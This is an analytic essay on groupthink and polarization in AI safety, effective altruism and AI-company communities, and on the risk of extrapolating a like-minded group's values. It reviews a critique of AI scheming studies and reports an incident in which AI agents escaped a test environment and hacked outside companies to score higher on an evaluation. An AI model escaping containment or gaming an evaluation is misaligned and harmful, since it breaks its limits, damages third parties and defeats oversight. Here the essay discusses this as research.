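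Baron would expect hidden doubts and one-sided discussion at the charity, but also at an accounting firm whose staff barely know each other. Breaking up friendships would therefore do little good. The risk would be greatest on hard questions where everyone knew the organization's view and few people trusted their own judgment. A shared mission could make this worse by strengthening members' identification with the charity, even though Mullen and colleagues found commitment to a task less worrying than members' liking for one another.

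The two positions also differ on what the visitor should conclude if she finds symptoms. Aldag and Fuller would treat each symptom as a separate problem that may or may not affect the charity's decisions. Baron would consider the symptoms real and probably harmful, but not evidence that the charity is worse than other organizations. To show that, she would need to examine comparable groups in the same way.

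### Which links in Janis's chain have support

Most direct tests date from the 1970s to the 1990s, and nearly all experiments used students making hypothetical decisions. Rose counts 24 variables in the model and concludes that researchers have adequately tested only a few. Official bodies that have since found groupthink, such as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2024, applied the theory without testing it.

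| Link in the chain | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A leader who pushes a preference narrows discussion | Supported | Four experiments and the coded cases, though partly true by definition |
| Lack of a methodical procedure leads to groupthink | Moderately supported | Coded cases, the DeLorean jury and most of the few experiments |
| Isolation from outsiders leads to groupthink | Weak | McCauley's cases, but mixed results in the one laboratory study |
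| Similar backgrounds lead to groupthink | Weak | McCauley's cases, with no direct laboratory test in Esser's review |
| Stress or threat leads to groupthink | Conflicting | Choi and Kim (1999) judge that threat, especially time pressure, promotes symptoms, but coded cases show little effect |
| Cohesion alone leads to groupthink | Not supported | No overall effect on decision quality in the meta-analysis |
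| Cohesion combined with threat leads to bad decisions | Weak | Experiments by one research team |
| The wish for agreement produces the eight symptoms together | Weak | A strong link in ten coded cases, but the symptoms rarely occur as a set |
| The symptoms produce defective decision-making | Weak | The same ten cases, with little support from experiments |
| Defective decision-making produces bad outcomes | Supported | A correlation across 19 international crises |
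| The whole chain, from preconditions to outcome | Untested | No full test known to Aldag and Fuller by 1993 |

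## Evidence about AI developer and AI safety communities

The evidence on whether AI communities polarize or suppress dissent comes from surveys, testimony and journalism. These sources can show whether the conditions that mattered in experiments are present, but not that discussion among members has changed anyone's views. The conditions are members who lean the same way, discussions that supply mostly one side's arguments, a prevailing view that everyone knows, and a penalty for contradicting it.

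Three communities should be considered separately. Many staff at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worry about their employers' products. Independent safety researchers work at nonprofits and universities, often on grants from a few donors. Effective altruism is a wider movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many of them work on global health or animal welfare. The three communities overlap. For example, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the founder and several researchers of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, came from AI companies, and METR has also hired from organizations that fund or recruit for effective altruist causes.

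### How alike the members are

In 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer, who had about five years' experience of effective altruism, compared its members' moral views with those of professional philosophers. In the movement's 2019 survey, 81% of respondents leaned toward consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, compared with 23% of philosophers. A smaller share of respondents than of philosophers leaned toward deontology, which emphasizes duties (3% versus 25%), or virtue ethics, which emphasizes character (7% versus 18%).

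The gap is large, but a movement that asks how to do the most good will attract consequentialists. Cremer herself suggested that either consequentialism is correct and the movement is more accurate than the philosophers, or something else, such as selection, shared reading or groupthink, produced the agreement. The share of consequentialists in the movement's earlier surveys did not rise steadily. It was 69% in 2014 and 2015, 64% in 2017 and 81% in 2019, and a change in who answered could explain the jump.

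The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. About 69% were men, 75% were white, and 70% placed themselves on the left or center-left, compared with 4.5% on the right. Nobody knows the makeup of the whole movement, so the survey team can't say how representative the respondents are, but it suspects that less engaged members were less likely to respond.

In 2024, the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that men outnumbered women almost nine to one among the alignment researchers, and that only four of them called themselves conservatives. Having so few conservatives may make little difference to how the researchers debug a model, but it could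 matter more when they advise on policy, because arguments that mainly conservatives know may never come up.

People with similar backgrounds can still disagree about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers to five of the statements. "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

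| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

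The safety researchers disagreed strongly with the other respondents on whether the risks are overstated, but only slightly on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. However, each of the safety researchers' nine averages is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and most of them had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded. Of all respondents, 77% had either never heard of coherent extrapolated volition or had only heard of it, so any debate about its merits probably involves a small part of the profession.

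A survey of more senior people found close agreement about when AGI would arrive but wide disagreement about the risk of existential catastrophe. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees beforehand and published the answers of the 59 who consented. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Asked for the year by which AGI would be 50% likely, the middle half of respondents gave answers between 2031 and 2036. But estimates of the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%.

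In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of answers to a roughly comparable question about automation ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120. More than two years of rapid progress and a less demanding definition may explain part of the difference. Selection probably explains some of the rest, because people who expect AGI to take a century have less reason to choose a career in AI safety.

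One researcher objected to how the organizers presented the summit survey. In his view, the organizers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, asked them to read memos by central figures, polled them, and then reported that leaders of the field agreed. An organizer replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. Both agreed that the group was made up of people focused on existential risk.

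Longer interviews reveal disagreements that a questionnaire can miss. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarizes interviews with 17 safety experts and reports more opposition to standard views than the interviewer had expected. Seven experts accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer looked for people with varied opinions, which may exaggerate the disagreement. But everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

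Independent safety researchers therefore largely agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but have fairly mixed views on how likely a catastrophe is and what would cause it. The experiments suggest they would polarize mainly on the first point. Members of the effective altruism movement as a whole agree more about morality than about AI. None of these surveys separates out the staff of the leading AI companies, so the evidence about them comes mainly from open letters and former employees.

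### What members think the others believe

AE Studio also asked respondents to predict their own community's answers. Effective altruists expected others to rate reducing existential risks, including those from AI, at an average of 4.43 out of 5 for how promising it is as a cause. The actual average was 3.84, and they rated global health and animal welfare higher. About 25% agreed that the movement should focus mainly on the long-term future, although respondents had predicted that more than 40% would.

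Alignment researchers made a similar mistake about timing. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. But they predicted quite accurately which research directions their field considered promising.

If people shift their views to compare well with their peers, as the social comparison account says, then a group whose members misjudge each other's views can move toward a position that few of them hold. A member who privately ranks AI risk below malaria may think she is out of step and say less about malaria, which further distorts the next person's impression of the group. AE Studio did not test whether this happens. It noted that the largest funders' priorities were closer to members' predictions of the community's views than to members' own views, so respondents may have inferred what the movement believes from where its money goes.

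An anonymous poll with published results would correct this kind of error cheaply.

### Insiders on hiring, deference and funding

Cremer thought the movement's wish to be efficient was weakening its ability to notice mistakes. People who want the most impact for each dollar prefer colleagues who already share their values, because working with them takes less debate. A group chosen this way has fewer people who find an outside criticism plausible enough to investigate. Its leaders then choose whom to hire and fund, and people who don't fit leave or never apply.

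Cremer argued that deference makes this worse. She described a culture that prizes intelligence and considers certain leaders highly intelligent. Members puzzled by a leader's decision can't tell whether they disagree with it or have failed to understand it, and asking may make them look slow. This resembles Robert Baron's conditions for groupthink, in which members identify with the group, know its prevailing view and doubt their own judgment. Cremer wrote that other members shared her worries but had kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. She said she did not know how common the problem was and asked the movement to measure it.

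In January 2023, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words. They argued that the movement welcomes "shallow" criticism, such as a proposal to rate a charity 12% higher, but resists "deep" criticism of its basic methods or prominent figures. They blamed this partly on funding, because critics who depend on a few closely connected donors have reason to stay silent even if the donors promise not to punish them.

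Their best example concerned Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was one of the movement's main donors until his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Earlier that year, someone entered an essay in a contest for criticism of the movement, warning about the risks of taking money from people like him. The author used a pseudonym to protect their career, and the essay won nothing. Hindsight makes the warning stand out, as in Janis's cases, but the author already feared being named before FTX collapsed.

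The contributors reached most of their criticisms separately, then discovered in private conversation that others agreed. That fits Asch's finding that having one ally makes people much more willing to speak up. The contributors' anonymity makes their testimony hard to check, and readers cannot investigate the cases they say they witnessed. The testimony may also be unrepresentative, because members who found the movement open to criticism had little reason to write 20,000 words about it.

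Other members have disputed the general argument. One agreed that the movement had a problem with hero worship, but thought that some of Cremer's examples were only politeness toward a guest answering questions online. Another argued that identifying with the movement could reduce groupthink, because seeking the truth is one of its central values. The same member suggested that without the movement, its parts would form separate communities for AI, animals and global health, each more uniform than the movement is now. The experiments on norms of critical discussion give some support to the point about truth-seeking, though less clearly for groups that already agree.

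### Moderates who leave

In his 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky described how departures can make a group more extreme. He asked why members of some cults seem to become more fervent after a prophecy fails. His explanation, much like Sunstein's later point about "exit", was that the members with the most doubts leave first and no longer restrain the rest. He compared this to cooling a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape. Yudkowsky concluded that groups should tolerate dissenters more than they might like to.

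The number of respondents to the effective altruism survey fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024, a period that included the FTX collapse, and the proportion who called themselves left-wing also fell. One member guessed that many left-wingers had quit over the movement's scandals. The survey team tested this by tracking respondents who had signed in or given the same email address in both years.

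It found no sign that left-wingers were especially likely to leave. About 77% of them were missing from the 2024 data, compared with 73% of people on the center-left and 74% in the center. Among the 79 people on the right or center-right, 85% were missing. This is weak evidence that people in this small minority were leaving faster, although anyone who changed email addresses or skipped the survey would also count as missing.

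Of the 228 left-wingers whom the team could follow, 61 had moved to the center-left, while 7 of 292 people on the center-left had moved left. The people who stayed had become somewhat more moderate, which is the opposite of polarization. Chance could explain some of this shift, as in the deliberative polls. The question was also about general politics, which members may not discuss much with each other. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for beliefs about AI, where the movement's prevailing view is better known.

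### Criticism of safety research as insular

Transformer's report argues that AI safety researchers have built their own system for training, funding and publishing. They often post findings on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of the same circles, or as papers that haven't been peer reviewed. To join the more selective Alignment Forum, researchers need the trust of existing members; working on alignment professionally isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual venues. One common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

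Donors connected with effective altruism dominate AI safety funding. Transformer reports that the largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The report discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's primary funder. This shows that writers can publicly criticize the field while taking this funder's money, though they may go easier on the field than outsiders would.

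The people Transformer interviewed had practical reasons for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet strangers. These are good reasons, but working this way still has the side effect Cremer described. The field may also be opening up. Applications to MATS, a leading training program, rose about twentyfold in three years, though that doesn't necessarily mean it chooses a wider range of people.

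In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, criticize research on whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. People who had raised a chimpanzee like their own child also judged whether her signs meant anything, and they recorded the most impressive examples without working out how many would occur by chance. Excitement about the ape research ended after the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unintentionally cueing him.

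Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the scheming studies. In one, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, then presented its wrong answers as a reason to worry that models might hide their abilities. Those answers could be ordinary obedience rather than concealment. In another, researchers defined cheating at chess broadly enough to include an unexpected move, which might only have been a bad one.

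Summerfield and colleagues suggest that the community's closeness may have contributed. A small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers. These authors had long argued that very powerful AI could arrive soon, and their sincere concern may incline them to see danger in ambiguous behavior. Summerfield and colleagues call this a risk of "groupthink", but they don't show that anyone suppressed doubts. Poor controls are common in many sciences, including some whose members hardly know each other. The criticism also came from people who take the danger seriously, so this part of the field evidently has internal critics.

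A researcher who had worked on four of the criticized papers welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. He agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need proper controls, but argued that a single example can be enough when the aim is to find any case where a safeguard fails. He rejected the objection to describing models as having beliefs and goals, because he thought such language was often the most accurate available. He also denied that his team had buried the artificial nature of one experiment in an appendix, saying they had stated it prominently.

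Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. This incident shows that a close-knit group with imperfect methods can be right to worry about AI systems breaking out of their limits, although it doesn't make up for the weak controls in the community's earlier experiments.

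### Open disagreement

AI safety researchers disagree in public, which is evidence that their community does not silence dissent. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length in 2008 whether AI would improve suddenly or gradually, and safety researchers still argue about it. Field cites the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 99%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the field's enthusiasm for one popular research area "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

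Effective altruists have also paid for criticism, most visibly through the 2022 contest. *Doing EA Better* seems to imply that such prizes reward shallow criticism. One could test this by having outsiders classify all the entries as shallow or deep, without knowing which had won, and then comparing the winners with the rest.

In a separate dispute, a writer complained that newcomers to AI safety must accept the arguments of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom before others will take them seriously. The writer argued that if everyone starts with the same few texts, their mistakes are likely to be correlated. A researcher who had worked on safety at OpenAI replied that he had entered the field despite disliking the approach of Yudkowsky's institute, and that the field was less uniform than the writer supposed. When asked whether others had entered in a similar way, he said that part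 of his job was to create more of them.

Resigning over a disagreement takes more sacrifice than voicing it. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the company was putting new products ahead of safety. Some of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier, partly because they disagreed with its direction. These departures show that not everyone conformed, but they also removed critics from OpenAI. Departures like these may narrow the range of views within each company even as they widen it across the industry.

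### Company staff and their open letters

Employees of AI companies can face formal restrictions on what they say, which Janis's theory of groupthink doesn't require. In a 2024 letter, current and former staff said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Shortly before the letter, OpenAI had said it would release most former employees from agreements not to criticize it. A former employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff at OpenAI checked research for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

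An employee who keeps quiet to obey a contract or protect her job may be just as worried, and legal protection could let her say so.

Staff have also opposed their employers openly. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* covers a letter asking for limits on military AI. Anthropic had rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept it. The signers said the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, and they offered the letter as a way to find out.

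The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28, 2026 is harder to interpret. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing "the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow AI down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate halt.

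One can read this as dissent, since more than a thousand people asked for a way to restrain the race their employers were in. It also brought together staff from four competing companies, who could see that others shared their concern.

The list of supporters makes the letter look more like a shared view. According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed it. Axios quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the industry may have to pace development. An employee who signs a letter alongside her chief executive risks much less than one who contradicts him, and she may feel some pressure to join.

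The signers may also have responded independently to the same evidence. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape only a week earlier, and Altman said the incident had affected him viscerally. Choosing among these readings would require knowing what the signers believed before the incident, whether they decided before learning who else had signed, and why most of their colleagues did not sign.

### Separating good arguments, selection and influence

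Field found that the people least worried about AI were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. One possible explanation is that the arguments are good and persuade people who learn them. Another is self-selection, if people who already worry are the ones who read about it. A third is group influence, because people who study the subject also join a community in which concern is normal. All three could affect the same person.

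The views of researchers outside AI safety provide some evidence for the first explanation. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%, and most of them did not work on safety. Some critics object to how the survey framed its questions. Even if the critics are wrong, the survey can help explain only why safety researchers think there is a serious risk, not why many of them put it much higher than other experts do.

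Field's survey came closest to a before-and-after test. Participants rated the nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages about AI or technology, and rated the statements again. This design can show whether reading a text changes people's minds, but not whether discussion does.

A direct test would first ask members privately for their views on several questions, how sure they are, and what they think the others believe. The questions should cover both facts, such as when AI will reach a certain ability, and values, such as whose wishes a powerful AI should follow. Researchers would then randomly assign members to discuss the questions with others who lean the same way, discuss them in a group that includes informed critics, or read the same material alone. Everyone would answer again in private afterward, and once more some months later. If like-minded discussion polarizes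 people, views should shift more in those groups than in the other two conditions. Some of the questions should be forecasts that can be checked within a year, to show whether the like-minded groups also became less accurate.

The researchers should run the test separately for company staff, independent researchers and the wider movement. They should also follow people who leave, since the survey team's analysis of political views shows that this is possible.

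Recruiting enough people would be the main difficulty, because each group counts as only one observation. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two conditions at the usual 5% threshold, a common rule of thumb calls for about

16 × (σ/δ)²

groups in each condition, where δ is the difference in the average shift and σ is the standard deviation of the groups' shifts. If σ is twice δ, each condition needs 64 groups, so two conditions with groups of three need 384 people. AE Studio's two surveys together reached about 375.

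A smaller version would take little work. The organizers of the 2026 summit already had 59 people's answers from before the meeting, and they could have asked the same questions again afterward. Without a comparison group, they could not have separated the effect of discussion from the effect of that week's news, but they would have learned whether attendees left more extreme, more alike or more confident than they arrived.

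## What would happen if a like-minded group's values were extrapolated

A developer could end up with a like-minded extrapolation base even if the wider AI community doesn't polarize. A small team might extrapolate only its own members' values, or trust only people who share its outlook. Nobody can run CEV today, but Yudkowsky described its steps in enough detail to work out what each would do to a mistake that every member of the group shares.

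The result would depend largely on the kind of mistake the group's members make. They may believe something false, they may never have heard a good argument against their view, or they may give something too much weight even after hearing every argument.

### Knowing more and thinking faster

Better information should correct a shared factual mistake as easily as a private one, because the AI doesn't rely on the group's belief about which box holds the diamond. Better information can also correct double counting. The three people who had read the same medical trial would learn that they had all relied on the same evidence, and their confidence would fall from 93% back to 70%.

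Learning the facts helps only people who would accept them. Yudkowsky imagines a version of Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's wish for box A "muddled", meaning self-contradictory, and wants such wishes to have less influence on the AI. If people hold their group's defining beliefs the way Fred holds his, those beliefs would also have less influence, which counts in the proposal's favor.

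Thinking faster, which includes thinking more cleverly, should remove mistakes in reasoning. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought. Extra thought is less reliable when people start from one-sided material. In Burnstein and Vinokur's 1975 experiment, people who learned what others had chosen shifted only if they had time to think about the reasons.

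Arbital's later account closes part of this gap. It idealizes a person in three ways: she has more accurate knowledge, considers more arguments, and knows herself better, with some added self-control. If the AI supplies arguments as well as time to think, members will hear the objections their group lacks. That would remove much of the cause of polarization that had the larger effects in Isenberg's meta-analysis. But members would still judge the new arguments by their own standards, which a like-minded group may also share.

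### Becoming the people they wished they were

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the killing as part of what Fred wants. The same reasoning would remove some group bias. If a designer took a bold position to impress her colleagues, and would be ashamed to learn that this was her motive, the AI's idealized version of her would not hold that position.

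Imagining the members as the people they wish they were can make a mistake worse if the mistake lies in their ideal. Suppose they all admire people who don't let sympathy affect their judgment, and wish to be more like that. Their idealized selves would be less moved by sympathy, and would see an outsider's complaint that they ignore suffering as a sign of a weakness they had outgrown.

The AI can't look up what wisdom is, so Yudkowsky has it start with a person's present idea of wisdom. It works out what she would think if she were wiser in that sense, then consults that wiser version about what wisdom is. He compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's current self. If people start from many different foothills and meet at the top, that is some evidence that there is only one mountain. If five like-minded people start from the same foothill, their meeting is little evidence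 of this, because they would probably arrive together however many mountains there are.

### Growing up together or apart

In the 2004 essay, the AI also models how people would influence each other if they "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky included this because he thought someone who made all her decisions alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to the person she would really become, and because he hoped social life would bring out people's kindness. The Karlsruhe experiment weakly supports that hope, since discussion led selfish groups to vote more generously, though most of the effect faded.

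With a like-minded base, however, the AI would be modeling something close to the discussions in which the citizens of Boulder and Colorado Springs became more extreme, and continuing them for much longer. Yudkowsky's proposal might avoid this, because the process may exclude social influences that it judges not worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Each person's extrapolation should also include only the parts of herself that she would want included.

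Most people would probably exclude from the extrapolation a change of mind that came from wanting to look bold. It is harder to exclude one that came from hearing several good arguments that all happened to favor the same side, because each argument is a reason they would want to count. Members might also reject any influence that makes like-minded groups more extreme if they are asked before the discussion, but afterward they may think of the same influence as how they came to see the truth.

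Arbital's list of three ways to idealize a person does not include growing up together. On that account, the AI idealizes each person separately and then looks for what most of them would want. This stops people from copying each other, but also from learning from each other. They lose less if the AI gives each person all the facts and arguments, just as groups in the pilot experiment had no need to pool information when every member had all the facts. Such an AI has less reason to simulate a discussion, but it may still have some, because people can come to care about others by living among them, which is different from learning facts about them.

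### The argument in seven claims

The AI would act on extrapolated wishes only where they cohere. As Yudkowsky defines it, coherence increases as more people agree and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and it decreases as people disagree. He wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific, and to listen carefully for a "no". In a late addition to the essay, he treated these rules as a guess about what people might eventually choose, and said the first version of the AI might not contain them. Even if it did, they would protect people only if someone whose wishes were being extrapolated objected.

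The worry about a like-minded base can then take this form:

1. The designers extrapolate only themselves, or people who think as they do.
2. These people share a mistake about what matters, which they would give up if they appreciated reasons that people outside the group have.
3. The extrapolation relies on the members' own standards for judging reasons, so the mistake can survive better information and longer thought.
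4. If the AI models the members influencing each other, they become more alike and more certain, and may move further in the direction they already leaned.
5. Agreement produced by mutual influence lowers spread, so it looks like coherence among people who reached the same view independently.
6. The AI acts where it finds coherence.
7. Nobody can reverse what it has done.

Therefore the AI may act irreversibly on a mistake that a wider base would have exposed.

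Mutual influence strengthens this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it. People who share a mistake will agree even if they never speak to each other. The least certain claims are that the designers share such a mistake and that it would survive idealization. The experiments can't test either claim, because no experimenter has given people unlimited knowledge.

The claim about spread needs a qualification, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work through the different possible outcomes instead of predicting just one. Suppose a discussion can tip either way depending on who speaks first, as an information cascade can. Every simulated discussion would end in agreement, but half would end on one side and half on the other, so an AI that simulated many of them would find a large spread and leave the question open. But if the members all lean one way at the start, nearly every discussion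 will tip that way, and running more simulations won't reveal a problem.

### Five designers and one trade-off

An invented example shows how the steps can interact. Five designers have to decide how often an AI should stop people from taking risks that endanger only themselves. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the designers stand at 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. The wider population divides into five equal parts, at 10, 30, 45, 60 and 80. Everyone overestimates how many people come to regret taking such risks, and learning the truth would lower everyone's number by 10.

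When the designers discuss the question, each moves halfway toward the group's average. Every member then shifts 10 points in the direction that average leans from the midpoint of 50. This is a large shift, though some of the older experiments found shifts of about that size. The AI acts only if the highest and lowest positions in its base are no more than 15 points apart.

| Base | Positions | Average | Highest minus lowest | Does the AI act? |
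|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers today | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 70 | 20 | No |
| Designers with the facts, separately | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 60 | 20 | No |
| Designers with the facts, after discussion | 65, 67.5, 70, 72.5, 75 | 70 | 10 | Yes, at 70 |
| Population with the facts | 0, 20, 35, 50, 70 | 35 | 70 | No |

Learning the facts lowered the designers' average from 70 to 60, and discussion then raised it back to 70. Their disagreement has halved, so the AI now acts, even though four-fifths of the informed population are at 50 or below.

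People who have lived in overprotective institutions know that a longer life can be worse if it lacks the freedom to make one's own mistakes. Suppose none of the designers has heard this argument, and that hearing it would lower each designer's number by 15. If they hear it after their discussion, their average falls from 70 to 55. If they hear it before, their average falls from 60 to 45, which is below the midpoint, so discussion then lowers it to 35.

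In both cases the designers end within 10 points of each other and the AI acts. The same people, with the same facts and the same argument, have given it two confident answers 20 points apart. An AI that tried both orders would detect the conflict and could hold back. If discussion made the designers more alike without making them more extreme, both orders would end at 45. The problem therefore depends on how strongly idealized people would still polarize, which nobody knows.

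### Whether better information is enough

A defender of a small base can object that under CEV, unlike in the example, a superintelligent AI would give the designers the missing argument at the start. This is a good reply if the designers have never heard the argument, but a weaker one if they hear it and are unmoved.

Whether the designers are then mistaken depends on what morality is. If being right about a value just means wanting what an idealized version of yourself would want, the designers may be right about their own values while most other people want something else. Using only the designers' values would then be objectionable because it is unfair. Evidence about group polarization adds little to that objection, which would hold even if the designers had never met.

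People also disagree about whether extrapolation would bring humanity together. Yudkowsky expected it to, because many disputes rest on different factual guesses, poor reasoning or impulses people would like to lose. He added that goodwill toward everyone adds up, while hatreds between groups tend to cancel out. A critic argues in the online post *CEV* that coherence becomes harder the further we extrapolate. Deliberation gives a mixed precedent, since participants in two large online deliberative polls converged on some issues and diverged on others.

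The case for extrapolating only the values of like-minded designers is weak whether or not well-informed people converge. If they do, the designers gain little except convenience by leaving everyone else out. If they don't, the designers' conclusions are a poor guide to anyone else's.

### Designers who would defer to everyone

Designers who care about everyone might extrapolate only their own values and expect their idealized selves to include everyone. Arbital notes that if including everyone turned out to be a mistake, this approach would avoid locking it in. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require the designers to be better than anyone else.

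It does require their wish to consult people to survive idealization, and caring about people is different from giving them a say. The designers in the example want to stop people from taking risks precisely because they care about them. Once idealized, they would understand each person's interests better than she does, and might conclude that asking her adds nothing. Discussion could strengthen that conclusion in a group that already leaned toward it. (In a group that leaned toward consulting everyone, it might strengthen that instead.)

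Some people prefer to extrapolate the values of a small group because they think it is safer. They can't also assume that the result would match an extrapolation from all of humanity, because then the small group would be no safer. Designers who sincerely mean to defer to everyone lose little by including everyone from the start, apart from the extra difficulty, while outsiders, who can't check whether the designers are sincere, have much more to lose if they are left out.

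### Choosing a better few

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an online post, argues openly for extrapolating the values of an unrepresentative group. It suggests winners of the Nobel Prizes other than the Peace Prize. It says that recording billions of people's minds may be impossible and that many people would refuse. It also argues that prizewinners are more likely than the average person to turn out kind after extrapolation, and that excluding everyone else from the starting point is a small injustice compared with the good or harm a superintelligent AI could do.

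The post also counts similarity as an advantage. People with similar ideas and few conflicting goals would produce less muddle and spread, so the AI would be more likely to find something to act on. But if the members are alike because they share a mistake, the AI would also be more likely to act on that mistake. The author concedes that a small group might come under the influence of one person or ideology.

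Critics of the post pointed out that prizewinners stand out mainly for their intelligence, which the extrapolation would give to everyone anyway. Choosing people by lottery would also solve much of the practical problem, because in a random sample of 1,000 people, the share holding a view will usually be within about 3 percentage points of its share in the whole population. But such samples would often leave out very small minorities. A group that makes up one person in 10,000 would have no members in about 90% of them.

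Yudkowsky disliked the idea of giving wiser people more weight, because somebody has to define wisdom. If the programmers define it, they are taking over the world by proxy. If the AI looks for people who consider themselves wise, it will find the wrong people. He also asked what would happen if the best people were not good enough, since the AI would then have to extrapolate them further and might as well extrapolate everyone.

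He did take seriously the danger that most people are worse than the designers. Perhaps only 20% of humanity would turn out kind, and the rest would vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. If so, extrapolating only a selected group's values might prevent a catastrophe. But the designers can't confirm that they belong to the 20% by asking each other, because a group that wrongly believed itself kind would also agree that it was.

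### Why Yudkowsky included everyone

Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were clever enough to build a superintelligent AI and afraid of getting it wrong. They would not follow advice to abandon Islam, but they might accept advice to extrapolate what people would want if they knew more, and to include the whole world in case they were mistaken. They could not persuade him to extrapolate only Muslims' values, so the most they could ask is that he include everyone. He tries to follow the advice he would give them.

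The thought experiment is useful because its aim is to find a rule that protects people from mistakes they don't know they share. In defense of the selective post, its writer answered that he would want al-Qaeda to extrapolate the values of all humanity, but could still judge that Nobel winners are a better choice. That may be true, but confident members of any like-minded group could give the same answer.

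Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. According to Arbital, everyone now alive is a simple group that rivals could settle on without negotiating, and living people, unlike the dead, can object if the designers leave them out. A commenter on that page disagreed, saying that others might find it just as natural to weight people by their present influence or to include everyone who has ever lived. Equal votes would also take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which could cause conflict.

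Including everyone won't correct a mistake that everyone makes. Yudkowsky suggests that future people may look back with horror on things that now seem normal, perhaps including keeping chimpanzees in cages. But few moral mistakes are universal, and a broad group includes the people who already object. Arbital argues that a minority who strongly want to protect animals could prevail if the majority has only a weak preference the other way. If one person in 20 holds a view, a random group of five will leave it out about 77% of the time, and a group of five chosen for agreeing with the majority will always leave it out.

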